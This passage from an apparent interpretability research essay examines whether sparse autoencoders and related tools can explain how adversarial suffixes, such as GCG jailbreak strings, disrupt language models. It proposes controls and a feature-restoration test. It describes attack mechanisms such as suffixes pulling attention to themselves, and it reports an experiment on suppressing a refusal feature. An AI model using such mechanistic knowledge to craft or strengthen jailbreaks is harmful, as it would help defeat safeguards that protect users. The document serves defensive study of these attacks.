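Newer SAEs reduce some of these problems. Matryoshka SAEs use nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the small ones need general features such as "animal". In Gemma 2 2B, they reduced the absorption rate for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less of the variation.

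### What the dictionary may miss

SAEs learn from natural text, but adversarial suffixes often look nothing like it. He et al., for example, trained their Qwen3 SAEs only on educational web pages and measured their accuracy on other pages from the same collection. Those results don't measure how well the SAEs describe gibberish in a chat.

SAEs may be especially likely to miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some active much more often than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions (counting a match when the cosine was above 0.8). The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. An attack could use rare features,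 so an SAE could describe ordinary text well and still miss the features that matter most to the attack.

A larger dictionary won't necessarily fix this, because Shi and colleagues report that large errors tend to occur in the same contexts for small and large dictionaries. But a large error isn't always important. Gurnee's finding that SAE errors have unusually strong effects depended partly on the choice of random directions for comparison.

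The amount of variation a component explains can also be a poor guide to its effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split concept vectors into two parts, using directions chosen for their effect on the model's future words. The first part contained only about 6–7% of the variation, but replacing it with the same part of another concept's vector put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the rest. A small part of Δh could therefore cause most of an attack's effect.

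The differences between SAEs trained from different random starting weights may be less damaging than the 30% overlap reported earlier suggests. That figure came from two large SAEs, whereas two small ones with 3,072 directions each had close matches for 94% of their directions. In another study that Shi and colleagues review, the directions that reappeared in separate training runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The directions that varied between runs lay mostly within a small subspace that did reappear. Researchers could therefore check whether several SAEs place a perturbation in the same subspace, even if they divide it into different directions.

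### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether an SAE needs to learn its directions. They trained ordinary SAEs on real language-model activations and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept its dictionary directions at their random starting values, the second kept its encoder weights fixed, and the third required each dictionary direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

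| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Given these scores, convincing labels are not enough reason to trust a description. An automatic label might accurately describe when a direction is active even if the model does not use that direction.

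These results are still consistent with SAEs learning something from training. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can gain a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, that is nearly 30 times the typical cosine between two random directions, so the third version can learn a lot. The other versions also keep some trainable parts. Researchers could distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones in a more demanding test, where they tried to control how GPT-2 small identifies a person in a sentence.

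SAEs have also done worse than other methods when researchers already know which concept they want. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues review, steering with SAE directions scored 0.165 out of 2, compared with 0.239 for steering with the difference between average activations and 0.894 for prompting the model. In another, classifiers built from SAE features were less accurate on average than logistic regression, including when training data were scarce or mislabelled. Better selection of SAE directions has since narrowed the gap in steering, but prompting still does better.

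Unlike in the comparisons with named concepts, nobody knows in advance which concepts an adversarial perturbation changes. An SAE can propose features that a researcher wouldn't have thought to test, a benefit those comparisons don't measure. But they do suggest that once an SAE has proposed a feature, such as "fiction", researchers should build a separate direction for it from example texts and check whether the perturbation shifts activations the same way along that direction.

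By late 2026, researchers had become more cautious about SAEs but had not abandoned them. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research". New open collections of SAEs continued to appear, including Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and the Qwen3 SAEs from He and colleagues. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 open questions about superposition and feature recovery, and judged two answered and 31 partly answered. Six had negative answers, including the question of whether dictionaries trained on real activations reliably recover a model's own features.

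### Tracing a change from layer to layer

An SAE describes an activation at one layer, but distinguishing interference from real evidence requires knowing how the earlier layers produced it. Transcoders, which use sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input, are better suited to this. If feature i in one layer has strength zᵢ and output direction Dᵢ, and feature j in a later layer reads its input along the direction uⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j is

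zᵢ (Dᵢ · uⱼ)

Researchers could calculate the contributions to a reading for the original and perturbed inputs, then take the difference. A rise in the "ostrich" reading should come from a few large contributions if it reflects real evidence, and from hundreds of small ones if it reflects interference.

The formula describes the transcoder, so it applies to the model only as far as the transcoder approximates the model well. Overlapping features also make the contributions hard to interpret. In a preliminary report that Shi and colleagues discuss, Chris Olah and others found that a connection between two features can combine a useful link with accidental overlaps, and that the overlaps can be about as large as the link. A large contribution would show that one feature affected another, but not that the model had learned a meaningful connection between them.

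An attribution graph combines many of these contributions into a map from the words of a prompt to the model's output. Error nodes hold whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. In an 18-layer model from Anthropic, transcoders that write to several layers raised the share of weighted paths that avoided error nodes from 37% to 61%. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers felt the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction could well be lower for adversarial gibberish, which is further from the training text.

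Attribution graphs have a more specific problem with suffixes because they treat the model's attention patterns as fixed. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes work largely by drawing the model's attention to themselves, so a graph could show what a suffix contributed after the model attended to it, but not why the model attended to it so strongly.

Two preliminary results suggest that examining individual features and their connections can still help. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions with 100% accuracy. Adding a harmful intention to the questions reduced accuracy to 48.1%, and suppressing one refusal feature raised it to 93%. This is close to the restoration test needed for adversarial perturbations, although the added text was readable and the researchers reported no broad check for side effects.

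In May 2026, Anthropic researchers gave a language model several features with similar descriptions and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to have caused a particular effect. When the model saw only texts that activated the features, the correct feature's average rank was 0.457, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When it also saw which later features each one affected, the average improved to 0.381. Connections between features therefore add some information that labels lack, but most of the ranking error remained.

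### Comparing ordinary and robust models

A crosscoder is a type of SAE that can learn one set of features for two models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. Training one on an ordinary model and an adversarially trained copy could show which features the copy has lost, and whether attacks on the ordinary model use them. This approach would avoid applying an SAE trained on one model to another, which failed badly when Morelli and colleagues tried it with CLIP.

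However, a crosscoder can show differences between models that don't exist. Researchers usually treat a feature as exclusive to one model if its vector is long in that model and very short in the other. Shi and colleagues report that a common version of the training penalty encourages such features. When researchers changed how the penalty combined the two lengths, the exclusive features disappeared.

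The features that seem exclusive to one model also tend to be active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many respond to several unrelated things. Limited space in the dictionary may be part of the reason. A shared feature helps reconstruct two models, so an exclusive one has to be active more often to be equally useful. In a toy model with known features, this difference appeared when the crosscoder had 1,024 directions for 700 features and disappeared when it had 4,096 directions for 450.

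A comparison of ordinary and robust models should therefore include a second crosscoder, trained on two ordinary models that differ only in their random starting weights. If it finds about as many exclusive features as the first, the first crosscoder's exclusive features are weak evidence about the effects of adversarial training. Researchers could then remove any features still of interest from the ordinary model and measure whether attacks become less effective.

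### A test for adversarial perturbations

The first step is to choose what to compare with the attack. Random strings alone are not enough, as the comparison by Saiyed and colleagues illustrates. A fuller set would include the following:

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| A paraphrase or synonym | Changes caused by ordinary rewording |
| Random tokens of the same length | Changes caused by adding any text |
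| Gibberish optimised for a harmless answer | Changes caused by optimised text in general |
| Unsuccessful suffixes from the same search | Changes that don't affect whether the attack works |
| Random activation changes of the same length and covariance | Matches with the dictionary that occur by chance |

Researchers would encode the original and changed activations separately, at the same later token position and in several layers. They would also fit Δh directly with signed values. For a fit that uses k directions, the share of the change explained is

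S(k) = 1 − ‖Δh − Σ cᵢdᵢ‖² / ‖Δh‖²

where the sum covers the k chosen directions and cᵢ is the fitted value for each. If ten directions explain 60% of a successful attack's change but only 15% of the change from harmless gibberish, the attack has an unusually compact description. If they explain 60% of both, the compactness has nothing to do with the attack.

Before using the method on real attacks, researchers should test it on changes they made themselves. They could add three known features strongly to one set of activations and 500 known features weakly to another. If the method returns similar lists of features for both, it can't distinguish a meaningful change from interference. Repeating the test with SAEs trained on other data or with different random starting weights would show how much the result depends on the particular SAE.

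The last step is to restore the chosen features. For a set A of features, this means replacing the perturbed activation with

h′ − Σ (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ

where the sum covers only the features in A. This keeps the reconstruction error and all the other features as they were in the perturbed activation. Tokens in the suffix have no counterpart in the original prompt. At those positions, researchers could use average values from harmless gibberish instead of the original values.

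Let m be the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. The share of the damage that the restoration repairs is

(m after restoration − m under attack) / (m originally − m under attack)

Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 before an attack, trails by 2 under attack, and leads by 2.5 after researchers restore ten features. The attack reduced the lead by 6, and restoring the features recovered 4.5 of that, or 75%.

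This number also needs a control, because undoing any large part of Δh moves the activation back towards the original. If the ten features account for 20% of the squared length of Δh, the control is to undo other parts that also account for 20%. If those parts repaired only about 15% of the damage, the ten features would have an effect that their size alone can't explain. Making the same edit on harmless gibberish would show whether it also disrupts unrelated behaviour.

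Finally, researchers should add only the ten changes to the original activation. If this produces the wrong answer, those changes are enough to cause the mistake at that layer. If restoring the features corrects the answer but adding the changes doesn't produce the wrong one, the attack also depends on something else, perhaps many weak changes or part of the reconstruction error.
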